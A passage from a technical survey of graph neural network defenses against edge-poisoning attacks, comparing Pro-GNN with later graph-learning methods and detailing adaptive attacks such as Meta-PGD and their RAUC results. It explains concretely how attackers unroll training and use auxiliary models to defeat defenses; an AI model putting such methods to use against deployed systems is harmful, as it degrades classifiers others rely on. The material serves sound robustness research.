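(This $\beta$ is unrelated to Pro-GNN's nuclear norm weight.) The computation grows linearly with the size of the graph, and the method ran on Pubmed without difficulty. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, the method scored 86.8%. Jin and colleagues reported 87.2% for Pro-GNN at the same attack budget.

Most of that accuracy came from the choice of network. β-GNN used GPRGNN, which scored 86.7% on the same attacked graph without any defense. On this graph, the largest in the original Pro-GNN experiments, undefended GPRGNN was therefore about as accurate as Pro-GNN, which learned 389 million edge weights. The comparison is only approximate because the results come from two papers, and Metattack had optimized its edges against a simplified GCN, not GPRGNN.

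### What the cost does to evaluation

Computationally demanding defenses limit the graphs that researchers can test. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their main experiments on two small citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, because most of the defenses could barely handle anything larger. They separately attacked one defense on ogbn-arxiv, whose 170,000 nodes are too many for Pro-GNN to process on ordinary hardware. They also found that a defense's effectiveness differed even between Cora-ML and Citeseer, so it is risky to assume that results from a few thousand nodes carry over to a large social or commercial network.

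A strong poisoning attack takes much more computation than training the defense once, because the attacker has to retrain the defense for each new set of flips. At 12 minutes per run, retraining Pro-GNN 200 times on Cora would take 39 hours for a single attack budget and data split. Backpropagating through training, as Metattack does with its surrogate, also requires the intermediate matrices from every step. Saving just one copy of $S$ for each of 100 steps would take 2.5 GB on Cora and 156 GB on Pubmed.

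Mujkanovic and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within a few hours on GTX 1080 Ti cards, but expected those with Pro-GNN to need several GPU days. They reduced the computation for their attacks partly by leaving out the nuclear norm when searching for edges to flip. Researchers who need to compare a new defense with several others before a deadline can download a graph that Metattack has already poisoned and train Pro-GNN on it in minutes. The time a proper attack takes thus favours the kind of test on which Pro-GNN looks strongest, and it offers little protection against an adversary willing to spend a few days on one valuable target.

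## Later defenses that learn the graph differently

Many later defenses keep Pro-GNN's idea of learning a better graph from the poisoned one but change how the learning works. Some replace a single term in its objective. Others drop the trainable matrix and the low-rank penalty and score each edge by comparing the two nodes it joins.

### Fitting the graph to longer paths

Pro-GNN's closeness term pulls $S$ towards the received adjacency matrix, including its false edges. Yang and colleagues also pull it towards powers of that matrix, replacing the closeness term with

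$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\|\hat S-\hat A^k\|_F^2$$

The hats mark matrices with self-loops added and entries scaled by degree, as in a GCN. An entry of $\hat A^2$ is large when many two-step paths join two nodes, which happens when they share neighbours. Yang and colleagues use powers up to $K=3$. They keep Pro-GNN's classification loss, alternating algorithm and all three penalties.

The two triangles joined by a false edge between nodes 3 and 4 show the effect of squaring:

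| Pair of nodes | Weight in $\hat A$ | Weight in $\hat A^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (genuine edge) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 (genuine edge) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 3 and 4 (false edge) | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 4 (no edge) | 0 | 0.07 |

Squaring halves the weight of the false edge and barely changes the genuine ones. Yang and colleagues argue that this helps because an attack can change only a small fraction of the longer paths. This is doubtful, because a two-step path uses two edges. If all nodes have the same degree, a false edge affects about twice as large a share of the two-step paths as of the edges. The table suggests a better explanation, which is that paths through the false edge are spread thinly over many pairs of nodes, while several paths join each pair within a triangle. An attacker could avoid much of the reduction by linking nodes that already share neighbours.

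The new target also works much like the low-rank penalty. The eigenvalues of $\hat A$, which measure the strength of its patterns, lie between −1 and 1. Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81 but 0.3 into 0.09, so weak patterns shrink proportionally much more than strong ones.

Under Metattack with 25% of the edges changed, the method scored 71.5% on Cora, compared with 69.7% for Pro-GNN, and 70.8% on Citeseer, compared with 69.0%. These gains are about the size of the variation between runs. With 5% or 20% of Cora's edges changed, the two methods had the same accuracy. The gain was much larger on Polblogs, where the method scored 83.0% with 25% of the edges changed, compared with 63.2% for Pro-GNN, although results there varied by about five points between runs. Polblogs has no node features for the smoothness penalty to use. Its blogs also average 27 links each, so shared neighbours probably carry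 much more information there than in Cora.

When Yang and colleagues used one power at a time, the original matrix worked best under light attack and the higher powers worked better as the attack got stronger. A defender who doesn't know how strong the attack is therefore has three more weights to choose.

### Replacing the classification loss

In *Unsupervised Deep Graph Structure and Embedding Learning* (2024), Shen, Shi and colleagues presented UPGNN, which keeps Pro-GNN's closeness term and all three penalties but learns the graph without labels. They avoided labels mainly because labels are expensive and because a graph learned without them can serve other tasks, such as clustering.

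UPGNN replaces the classification loss with an objective that maximizes the mutual information between each node's learned representation and its neighbourhood, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A small network learns to score pairs that combine one node's representation with another node's features, giving high scores when the second node is a true neighbour and low scores when it is chosen at random. A second part of the loss compares the similarity of two nodes' representations with the learned weight of the edge between them. UPGNN uses the labels only after this training, to fit a logistic regression classifier.

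Shen and colleagues did not compare UPGNN with Pro-GNN. But their figures for the undefended GCN on Cora exactly match those of Jin and colleagues, so it is reasonable to compare UPGNN's results with the published Pro-GNN results. The table gives accuracy under Metattack.

| Cora, share of edges changed | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPGNN | 78.07 | 76.20 | 74.16 | 72.57 | 71.41 |
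| Pro-GNN | 82.27 | 79.03 | 76.40 | 73.32 | 69.72 |
| Pro-GNN's lead | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1.7 |

Pro-GNN's lead shrinks steadily as the attack grows. The two-stage version of Pro-GNN, which also learned its graph without labels, did worse than joint learning under light attack and slightly better under the heaviest. The two experiments together make it likely that labels help to correct a lightly poisoned graph and become useless or harmful in a heavily poisoned one. (On the clean graph UPGNN was slightly ahead, at 83.6% compared with 83.0%, so the pattern does not extend to zero.)

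Shen and colleagues also tested each term of the objective alone on Cora. The low-rank penalty did best, as it had in Pro-GNN, but under heavy attack every single-term version was less accurate than a method that used only the raw features. The full method remained more accurate than that method. A variant that restricts the singular value decomposition to a small matrix ran about ten times as fast, with slightly lower accuracy in most cases.

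### STABLE: representations the attacker did not target

*Reliable Representations Make A Stronger Defender* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) moved further away from Pro-GNN. It builds on defenses that weight an edge by how similar its two ends are, and examines what information the defender should compare. Its first experiment used Metattack on Cora and included GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard, which compare raw features, and GRCN, which compares the representations that a GNN learns while training on the labels.

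| Cora, share of edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Points lost by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRCN | 86.12 | 80.78 | 72.42 | 65.43 | 20.7 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.79 | 80.23 | 74.65 | 73.11 | 8.7 |
| GNNGuard | 78.52 | 77.96 | 74.86 | 72.03 | 6.5 |
| Undefended GCN | 83.56 | 76.36 | 71.62 | 60.31 | 23.3 |

GRCN performed best on the clean graph but lost almost 21 points at 20% perturbation. Li and colleagues explain that an attack designed to ruin a classifier also ruins the representations the classifier learns. The feature-based defenses lost only six to nine points, but they started lower because they delete many genuine edges between papers with different vocabulary.

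STABLE therefore learns representations that include information from the edges but do not depend on the labels. It takes the poisoned graph and the features and proceeds as follows:

1. Delete every edge whose ends have a feature similarity below a threshold. This gives a rough first cleaning.
2. Make several copies of the cleaned graph, and in each copy restore a small random selection of the deleted edges.
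3. Train a one-layer GCN so that each node's representation in the cleaned graph matches a summary of each copy, while representations made from shuffled features do not.
4. Score pairs of nodes by the cosine similarity of their representations, and delete the edges of the received graph that score below a second threshold.
5. Add edges between each node and the nodes most similar to it. *Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the refinement as a top-$k$ selection, which keeps a fixed number of the best matches.
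6. Train a modified GCN on the refined graph, using the labels for the first time.

Step 2 randomly restores some of the deleted edges in each copy. Many of the deleted edges are adversarial, so each copy resembles the cleaned graph after a mild new attack. Training the representations to agree across these copies makes them less sensitive to false edges.

STABLE's first cleaning step is crude: on Cora with 20% of the edges changed, it deleted 691 adversarial edges and 1,014 genuine ones. Li and colleagues count 259 of the genuine deletions as helpful because those edges joined papers of different classes, but the other 755, or 44% of all deletions, were useful edges. If the graph had 5,069 edges before the attack, as in the Pro-GNN experiments, this step deleted a fifth of the genuine ones. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) criticizes STABLE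 mainly for losing these edges. The later steps can recover some of them, but only if the learned representations still show that the nodes belong together.

Li and colleagues report that STABLE outperformed existing defenses on four benchmark graphs. Part of that advantage may come from the final classifier, a GCN, because they also changed how it scales messages by node degree. They attribute some of the GCN's weakness to the original scaling.

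Li and colleagues consider STABLE's representations reliable because attacks do not directly target the objective used to learn them. This is true of Metattack, which tries to damage a classifier trained on labels. It would not be true of an attacker who knew about STABLE, but they explicitly assume that the attacker does not know the defense.

Another weakness can appear even without such an attacker. *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense Against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 paper, observes that perturbations can make the two ends of a false edge look more alike in the learned representations. Averaging over neighbours would have this effect, since linked nodes absorb some of each other's features. This added similarity makes the false edge seem more genuine. STABLE's first cleaning reduces the problem, but only for the edges it catches. The 2025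 paper also tries to learn its representations from cleaner graphs, using an anomaly detection model.

### RS-GNN: predicting links from features

In the experiments described so far, the classifier had labels for 10% of the nodes. *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses labels for only 1% of the nodes on most graphs, which in Cora is about 27 papers for seven classes. A two-layer GCN learns only from nodes within two links of a labelled node, so with this few labels it learns from only a small part of the graph. On Citeseer, about 80% of the nodes played no part in training. Tripling the number of edges by adding random ones reduced that share to about 30%.

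Dai and colleagues concluded that a defense should add useful edges as well as remove false ones, whereas Pro-GNN's sparsity penalty pushes the other way. Their method, RS-GNN, uses a small neural network that never looks at a node's neighbours. It turns the features $x_i$ of each node into a vector $z_i$ and predicts the edge weight

$$w(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i^\top z_j)$$

The received edges serve as training examples. For each linked pair, the network minimizes

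$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\big(w(i,j)-1\big)^2$$

so it should predict a weight near 1, but an edge between dissimilar nodes counts for less. In the example of the database paper $v$, with $\sigma=0.5$, the genuine edge to $u$ would count 0.92 and the false edge to $w$ only 0.14. For randomly chosen pairs without an edge, the target weight is 0, and dissimilar pairs count for more.

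In their experiments, however, Dai and colleagues set $\sigma=100$. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 binary word features, so the squared difference between two papers cannot exceed 1,433, and the factor for a linked pair cannot fall below $\exp(-0.1433)\approx0.87$. If the code follows the published formula, the weighting hardly distinguished false edges from genuine ones on Cora. The protection probably came from the network. A small network that takes only features as input cannot easily memorize thousands of separate edges, so it has to learn the patterns that most of them share.

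RS-GNN scores only the received edges and the pairs linking each node to the $K$ nodes with the most similar features, where $K$ is 100 for Cora. Candidates with a predicted weight above 0.1 go into the learned graph, and a GCN trains on this graph jointly with the link predictor. An additional loss term encourages nodes joined by a predicted weight above 0.8 to have similar class predictions, which spreads information from the few labels to more nodes.

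The table shows accuracy after Metattack changed 15% of the edges.

| Graph | Labelled nodes | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN | RS-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1% | 26.8 | 48.3 | 41.7 | 70.8 |
| Cora-ML | 1% | 13.2 | 48.9 | 18.2 | 73.2 |
| Citeseer | 1% | 26.6 | 57.9 | 41.6 | 68.0 |
| Pubmed | 10% | 73.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 86.3 |

With so few labels, Pro-GNN gave little protection on Cora-ML, where random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%. It was also less accurate than the undefended GCN on clean graphs, by ten points on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer. Bad settings are a less likely explanation here than in other people's comparisons, because Dai and colleagues tuned every baseline on the validation nodes and Pro-GNN's first author, Wei Jin, co-wrote the RS-GNN paper.

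RS-GNN also led under random noise and under Nettack, where it reached 67.8% on Cora compared with 49.7% for Pro-GNN. Its advantage was negligible on Pubmed, the only graph with 10% of its nodes labelled. But in a separate test on Cora under Metattack, RS-GNN still clearly beat the other methods with up to 6% of the nodes labelled.

RS-GNN learns its graph from features and adds edges between similar nodes, so some of its accuracy under attack may reflect only how well the features predict the classes. The main comparison does not test this because it does not include a network that ignores the edges. An ablation supports keeping neighbours out of the link predictor. When Dai and colleagues replaced the feature-only network with a GCN, accuracy fell sharply, presumably because false edges then distorted the link predictions.

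RS-GNN drops the low-rank and sparsity assumptions and relies more heavily on feature similarity, so it needs clean features. When In and colleagues tested it on Cora with both Gaussian noise in the features and a 25% Metattack, its accuracy dropped significantly. SLAPS, which also builds its graph mainly from features, had the same problem.

### SG-GSR: learning from trusted edges

RS-GNN treats every edge in the graph it receives as an example of a real link, even though some are false. SG-GSR, by In and colleagues, first selects the edges that look most trustworthy and trains a link predictor only on those.

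SG-GSR gives each edge in the received graph two scores. One is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features, and the other measures how close the nodes are in the graph, using node2vec, a method that assigns coordinates to nodes based on their surroundings. SG-GSR keeps an edge only if it ranks near the top on both scores, for example in the best 20% of each. Requiring both helps when someone has altered the features, because an edge needs more than high feature similarity to be trusted.

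The selected edges serve as positive examples, and random pairs of nodes without an edge serve as negative ones. A graph attention network learns to tell them apart while learning to classify the labelled nodes. SG-GSR then applies the trained network to the whole poisoned graph, giving low weight to edges that look unlike the selected ones. Unlike PA-GNN, it finds its clean examples within the attacked graph.

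In and colleagues found two problems with this selection. When they kept 40% of the edges, about 95% of those were genuine, yet a classifier trained with them was far less accurate than one trained on a clean graph, because the selection had discarded many genuine edges. The selected edges were also concentrated on well-connected nodes, so the link predictor learned little about nodes with few links. Most nodes in real graphs have few links, and these nodes are easier to attack.

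SG-GSR addresses the first problem by using the labels to add edges to the trusted set. It addresses the second by grouping nodes by degree and training a separate link predictor for each group, so that well-connected nodes cannot dominate. In and colleagues report better accuracy than existing defenses under attacks on the whole graph, attacks on chosen nodes, and altered features. They also built new test graphs that simulate fraudsters writing fake product reviews, which is closer to a real threat than flipping a fixed share of citations.

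The trusted set comes from the attacked graph, so its quality depends on the attack. An edge added by the attack can move the two nodes it connects closer together in the node2vec embedding. If those nodes also have similar features, the edge may enter the trusted set and train the predictor to accept similar edges.

A defense that uses labels to add edges depends on those labels being correct. SG-GSR has this dependence, while RS-GNN and STABLE need correct features, as In and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on DA-GNN. DA-GNN allows for errors in the features, edges and labels together. It estimates which edges in the given graph are false by measuring how well the model predicts each edge early in training, on the reasoning that the model learns regular edges before irregular ones. An attacker who chose edges that fit the regular pattern would defeat that test too.

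### GADPN: choosing the rank automatically

*GADPN* (Deng and Liu, 2026) returned to the low-rank assumption. In GCN-SVD, the user sets how many singular values to keep, while GADPN searches for the best number. It tries a rank, briefly trains a classifier on the resulting graph, and uses the validation accuracy to decide which rank to try next.

The chosen ranks are surprisingly high. For Cora, GADPN kept an average of 1,950 singular values, or 72% of the number of nodes, whereas Entezari and colleagues had kept ten. The share was 72% to 76% for the three citation graphs and 40% for Actor, a graph of actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages. On Cora and Citeseer, the low-rank step alone made the classifier less accurate than using the original graph. These results show that useful information on citation graphs is not confined to a few strong patterns, but they come from clean graphs,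 so they do not show which rank would best remove an attack.

GADPN is also poorly suited to removing false edges. It deletes at most 1% of the edges, and it chooses them at random. It then uses the low-rank version of the remaining graph to decide which edges to add, and combines them as

$$A_E=A-\Delta A+\alpha A_P$$

where $\Delta A$ contains the deleted edges and $A_P$ the added ones. Every other received edge remains at full weight, so at least 99% of an attacker's additions would typically survive.

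Deng and Liu tested GADPN on unattacked graphs, where it raised the GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 83.2% on Cora and from 34.4% to 60.4% on Chameleon. The Chameleon gain looks less impressive because an undefended GCN tested by Aslan and colleagues scored 51.5% on that dataset even after Metattack had changed 20% of the edges. Deng and Liu probably used a weak baseline or a harder version of the task.

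### Assumptions kept and attacks tested

The table shows which of Pro-GNN's assumptions each method kept and which attacks its developers tested it against. An assumption counts as kept if the method builds it into a penalty, a filter or a score.

| Method | Low rank | Sparsity | Similar neighbours | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-order method | Yes | Yes | Yes, if features exist | Metattack, Nettack, random edges |
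| UPGNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Metattack, Nettack, random edges |
| STABLE | No | No | Yes | Metattack and others that do not know the defense |
| RS-GNN | No | No, adds edges | Yes | Metattack, Nettack, random noise |
| SG-GSR | No | No | Yes, plus closeness in the graph | Attacks on the whole graph, on chosen nodes and on features; simulated fraud |
| GADPN | Yes | No | No | None in its main comparison |

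Feature similarity is the most durable of the three assumptions. Every method in the table with results under attack uses it in some form, so the later methods do not provide independent kinds of protection. Most of them would have difficulty recognizing an edge between nodes that have similar features but belong to different classes.

All the tests in the table use transfer attacks rather than adaptive ones, so a higher score than Pro-GNN's means only better resistance to those transfer attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven defenses adaptively, but none of these six methods was among them.

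*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* provides limited evidence that optimizing an attack against the actual model does not always make it much stronger. It tested two versions of PR-BCD, an attack that resembles PGD but considers only a random block of node pairs at a time, which lets it handle larger graphs. One version optimizes against a fixed substitute model and the other directly against the model under attack, and the damage they did differed only marginally. However, the benchmark did not adapt the attack to the way each defense filters or relearns its edges.

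## Attacking Pro-GNN's whole training procedure

Research on image classification showed the value of testing defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defense works. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defenses. Mujkanovic and colleagues applied this kind of test to graphs. They collected 49 published defenses for GNNs and found that hardly any of the developers had tested their own defense with an adaptive attack.

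They sorted the 49 defenses by method and chose seven to cover the main categories, usually the most cited in each. They chose before running any experiments and reported every defense they tested, so they could not select the weak ones afterwards. Pro-GNN represents the methods that learn a graph with help from the labels. The others are GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, RGCN, GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. GRAND trains on copies of the node features with random parts removed, and penalizes predictions that differ between copies. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over a node's neighbours with an approximate median, which a single unusual neighbour cannot move far.

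### The test conditions

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested on Cora-ML and Citeseer, randomly splitting each graph's nodes five times into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test. Global attacks tried to lower accuracy on the whole test set and could flip up to 15% of the edges. Each local attack targeted one node and could flip up to twice as many edges as the node had. The researchers drew 120 targets per split for the local attacks, 20 from each of six groups ranging from nodes with one edge to nodes with 15 to 25. The Nettack test in the Pro-GNN paper used only nodes with more than ten edges. They ran both global and local attacks as poisoning and as evasion, for four settings in total.

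Many of the defenses did badly with their published settings, so the researchers looked for settings that made each defense more robust to adaptive attacks without changing its accuracy on the clean graph. This favored the defenses, since a real defender cannot tune against a future attack. The researchers tuned the undefended GCN in the same way, whereas Jin and colleagues had run it with default settings.

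The attacker knew the model, its weights and all the data, including the true classes of the target nodes, which Metattack's attacker has to guess. This is a strong assumption, but the comparison with the undefended GCN is fair because its attacker knew just as much.

The researchers also changed what the attacker maximizes. Earlier attacks usually maximized cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. With two classes, a node's margin is the score of its true class minus the score of the other. Pushing an already misclassified node from a margin of −3 to −6 raises the cross-entropy by 2.95, though the prediction stays the same. Pushing another node from 0.5 to −0.5 changes its prediction but raises the loss by only 0.50. An attacker who follows cross-entropy would therefore use flips on the first node. One replacement was the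 negative hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which levels off for confident predictions. It rises by 0.005 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

### Gradients through training

To poison Pro-GNN, an attacker needs to know how changing an edge in the received graph $A$ would affect the model at the end of training. Training produces two things, the classifier's weights $\theta_T$ and the learned graph $S_T$, where $T$ is the number of updates. Both depend on $A$, so the effect of one entry on the attacker's loss has two parts:

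$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA_{ij}}=\Big\langle\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial\theta_T},\frac{d\theta_T}{dA_{ij}}\Big\rangle+\Big\langle\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial S_T},\frac{dS_T}{dA_{ij}}\Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first term measures how the edge changes what the classifier learns, and the second measures how it changes the cleaned graph that the classifier uses. Each update of $\theta$ and $S$ is a function of the previous values, so a program can unroll the training, which means storing all $T$ updates and applying the chain rule backwards from the last to the first.

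The second part, which ordinary Metattack lacks, lets an attacker account for the graph cleaning. If Pro-GNN reduces a false edge's weight to almost zero whatever weight it starts with, then $dS_T/dA_{ij}$ is close to zero for that edge, and the search moves to edges that survive the cleaning.

Besides running Metattack with such gradients, Mujkanovic and colleagues fed them into PGD and called the result Meta-PGD. It was often stronger than Metattack.

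### Why the first attempts failed

They first tried a method that needed less computation. They ran PGD against a trained Pro-GNN model, then trained Pro-GNN again on the resulting graph. The attack worked only if the second training used the same random seed, which sets the classifier's starting weights.

Pro-GNN's training can end with a different learned graph for each seed, so flips that exploit the details of one run may have no effect on another. A researcher who stopped at this point could easily have mistaken this sensitivity for robustness and reported that Pro-GNN had withstood an adaptive attack.

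The remedy was to train several auxiliary models on the clean graph, each with its own seed, and to use a randomly chosen one at each PGD step. This favours flips that hurt the defense in general. With five models, a flip whose gradient is 1 on one model and 0 on the other four has an average gradient of 0.2 over many steps, while a flip whose gradient is 0.5 on all five has an average of 0.5. PGD would select the second flip over the first, and the second is also more likely to work against a model the attacker has never seen.

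The nuclear norm also makes every auxiliary model slow to train and obstructs the gradients. Automatic differentiation of a singular value decomposition divides by $\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2$ for pairs of singular values, which fails when two of them are equal and gives huge numbers when they are close. The earlier six-node graph without self-loops has equal singular values, with 1.73 and 1 each appearing twice. The shrinking step also creates flat regions. With a threshold of 0.5, it sets the singular value of 0.41 to zero, and would do the same to a slightly larger value. The attacker therefore gets no gradient from that pattern, even though a bigger change to the graph would bring it back.

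Mujkanovic and colleagues left out the nuclear norm both when they trained the auxiliary models and when they unrolled the training. Leaving it out of the auxiliary models did not weaken the attack, even though Jin and colleagues had found the nuclear norm to be the most useful single component against Metattack. The attacker needs only a stand-in that responds to flips in roughly the same way as the full method, and the simplified version was evidently close enough.

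The search also got stuck. PGD sometimes settled on a set of flips that did little damage, so the researchers restarted it from other random points. Meta-PGD stalled soon after it began, so they started it from a strong set of flips that it had already found for the GCN. The Meta-PGD attack on Pro-GNN therefore begins as a transfer attack, which the search then improves.

The researchers needed all of these measures. They had broken GCN-SVD with a theoretical insight about which added edges survive a low-rank approximation, but Pro-GNN has too many interacting parts for one such insight to be enough. They describe the work as "engineering and tinkering". For comparison, a first working attack took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and three days for GCN-SVD.

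### The intact defense decides the score

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out Pro-GNN's nuclear norm only when searching for flips. For the final score, they trained the complete defense on the attacked graph, so the score measures the robustness of Pro-GNN itself. A poor simplification would have led them to weak flips, making Pro-GNN look more robust than it is. It could not have made Pro-GNN look less robust, because a real attacker could produce any graph within the budget.

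For each budget, they kept the attack that lowered accuracy the most. They also tried the graphs made for the other models and for smaller budgets, since an attacker allowed 100 flips can stop at 80.

### RAUC, the robustness score

RAUC, or relative area under the curve, is the scaled area between a model's accuracy curve under attack and the accuracy of the structure-blind baseline:

$$\text{RAUC}\ \propto\ \int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

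Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the baseline's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. The scores below are fractions, and a perfect model scores 1.

Suppose one model's accuracy starts 12 percentage points above the baseline and falls in a straight line, reaching the baseline when the attacker has changed 6% of the edges. The area, before scaling, is ½ × 12 × 6 = 36. A second model starts 10 points above and falls in a straight line to the baseline at 8%, which gives 40. The second model scores better, although it is less accurate on the clean graph. A defense scores poorly if it keeps its accuracy steady under attack by sacrificing most of its accuracy on the clean graph.

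Local attacks eventually misclassify almost every target, so for those the researchers simply used the area under the whole curve.

### Results for the seven defenses

The adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The non-adaptive attacks were flips computed against a GCN with common settings. For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the strongest of several methods. They expected their non-adaptive attacks to be a slightly harder test than those in most earlier work.

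Almost half of the defenses were less accurate than the undefended GCN under global attacks, and most of the others were about as accurate. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their developers had reported. GCN-SVD did worst by far. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell to 24% when the attacker poisoned 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% under an evasion attack on 5% of the edges.

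The defenses with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to be more robust. In image classification, by contrast, researchers have found that making models more robust lowers their accuracy. The difference may only mean that none of these defenses was robust enough for its accuracy to drop.

### Pro-GNN and the undefended GCN

The table gives RAUC on Cora-ML for the GCN and Pro-GNN, each tested against both the strongest global attack made for the GCN and the strongest made for Pro-GNN.

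| Setting | Attack made for | GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | GCN | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Poisoning | Pro-GNN | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evasion | GCN | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Evasion | Pro-GNN | 0.28 | 0.21 |

On Cora-ML, the GCN and Pro-GNN both score 0.10 for poisoning and 0.21 for evasion under the strongest attack found for each model. Learning the graph therefore gave no extra robustness, at least to two decimal places.

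The evasion results also show how misleading transfer attacks can be, because the model that the attacker did not optimize against looks better each time. Pro-GNN looks better than the GCN on graphs attacked through the GCN (0.27 against 0.21), which is the kind of test that Jin and colleagues ran. On graphs attacked through Pro-GNN, the GCN looks better by about the same amount (0.28 against 0.21), although it has no defense.

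Poisoning is the more relevant setting for Pro-GNN because it learns its graph during training. In this setting, even the attack made for the GCN left Pro-GNN only 0.02 ahead, a much smaller lead than the 2020 results would suggest. The tuned GCN, the stronger attacks and the focus on small budgets may all have contributed to the difference.

Since Pro-GNN had little advantage under the transferred attack, it also had less to lose than some rivals. Its own attack lowered its poisoning score by 29%, from 0.14 to 0.10. GNNGuard fell by 62%, from 0.26 to 0.10. (These percentages are not directly comparable with the 40% average, which uses attacks on an untuned GCN as its starting point.)

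For Citeseer and for local attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues show Pro-GNN's results in the main paper only as plots, without printed values. The vertical axes of the global-attack plots extend about four percentage points above and below the GCN. For local attacks, they conclude that most of the defenses showed little or no gain over the GCN.

### Graphs attacked through Pro-GNN

Attacking Pro-GNN takes a lot of computation, but the resulting poisoned graphs also harm other models. The next table gives the RAUC on Cora-ML for these models when trained on the poisoned graphs.

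| Model trained on the poisoned graph | Graph made for GCN | Graph made for Pro-GNN | Graph made for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Among graphs made for a different model, the one made for Pro-GNN did the most damage, or tied for the most, to each of the other seven models. It left the six defenses in the table with an average score of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the graph made for the GCN. It even hurt the GCN more than the GCN's own attack did, the only one of 16 cases (eight models in two settings) in which a model's own attack was not the strongest.

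This is probably partly because the attack started from strong flips against the GCN, and the search then had to make them work against a second model. The flips also closely resemble those made for the GCN. Nearly all of them add edges, with deletions making up 0.6% of the strongest global attacks on Pro-GNN and 0.1% of those on the GCN. Both kinds of attack mostly use nodes with about two links. The attack on GCN-SVD instead adds edges to nodes with about 20 links, and the resulting graphs hardly affect other models.

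Evasion attacks made for Pro-GNN do not transfer as well. Against five of the same six defenses, evasion attacks made for the GCN did more damage.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defenses. Training a defense on them takes the same effort as training it on a graph poisoned by Metattack, and a defense that loses its advantage on even one of them is not robust in the worst case. Passing the test proves much less, since GCN-SVD scores at least 0.14 on every poisoned graph made for another model but 0.02 on the one made for GCN-SVD itself.

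### Later adaptive tests

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) later provided some of the missing numbers. It tested Pro-GNN and other models with adaptive evasion attacks on single nodes. The table shows the percentage of target nodes in Citeseer that each model still classified correctly. The budget is the number of flips as a share of the target's links.

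| Budget | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.3 | 44.7 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 80.0 | 42.7 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Structure-blind network | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

Pro-GNN does slightly worse than the GCN at the two smaller attack budgets and slightly better at 100%. Even at 20%, both do far worse than the network that ignores the graph structure. These results agree with the earlier ones, in a setting where Pro-GNN's values had been available only from a plot.

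Hou and colleagues found that Soft-Median-GDC, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN were the three existing methods that clearly did better than the GCN. All three change how a node combines information from its neighbours, without changing the graph. They reduce the influence of neighbours with unusual values, as a median does, but each false edge still biases the result slightly. With enough false edges, these methods also did worse than the network that ignores graph structure.

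To remove this remaining pull, Hou and colleagues proposed a penalty on the difference between neighbours that stops growing once the difference passes a threshold $\gamma$. Below the threshold, an edge pulls its two ends together with a strength proportional to $1-y/\gamma$, where $y$ is the difference. Above it, the edge has no pull. For the database paper $v$, ignoring the scaling by degree, the genuine neighbour $u$ is at a distance of 0.14 and the false neighbour $w$ at 0.71. With $\gamma=0.5$, the pull from $u$ has a strength of 0.72 and the pull from $w$ is zero. Hou and colleagues report much better robustness for their method under adaptive attack, so they do not conclude from the earlier results that a GNN can't be defended. However, they designed both the defense and the attacks on it, and a stronger attack could lower the numbers.

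*ProTransformer* (2024) reports an adaptive PGD attack on Cora-ML that gives a similar picture for three of the other defenses. At a budget of 10%, the GCN kept 69.6% accuracy, RGCN 69.1%, GNNGuard 70.2% and GRAND 70.7%. The paper's own method, a graph attention network with a more robust way of averaging, kept 75.5%. At 40% the gap was much wider, with 66.5% for the new method and between 46% and 52% for the other four. (The new method is called Pro-GAT, but it has no connection to Pro-GNN and does not learn a graph.)

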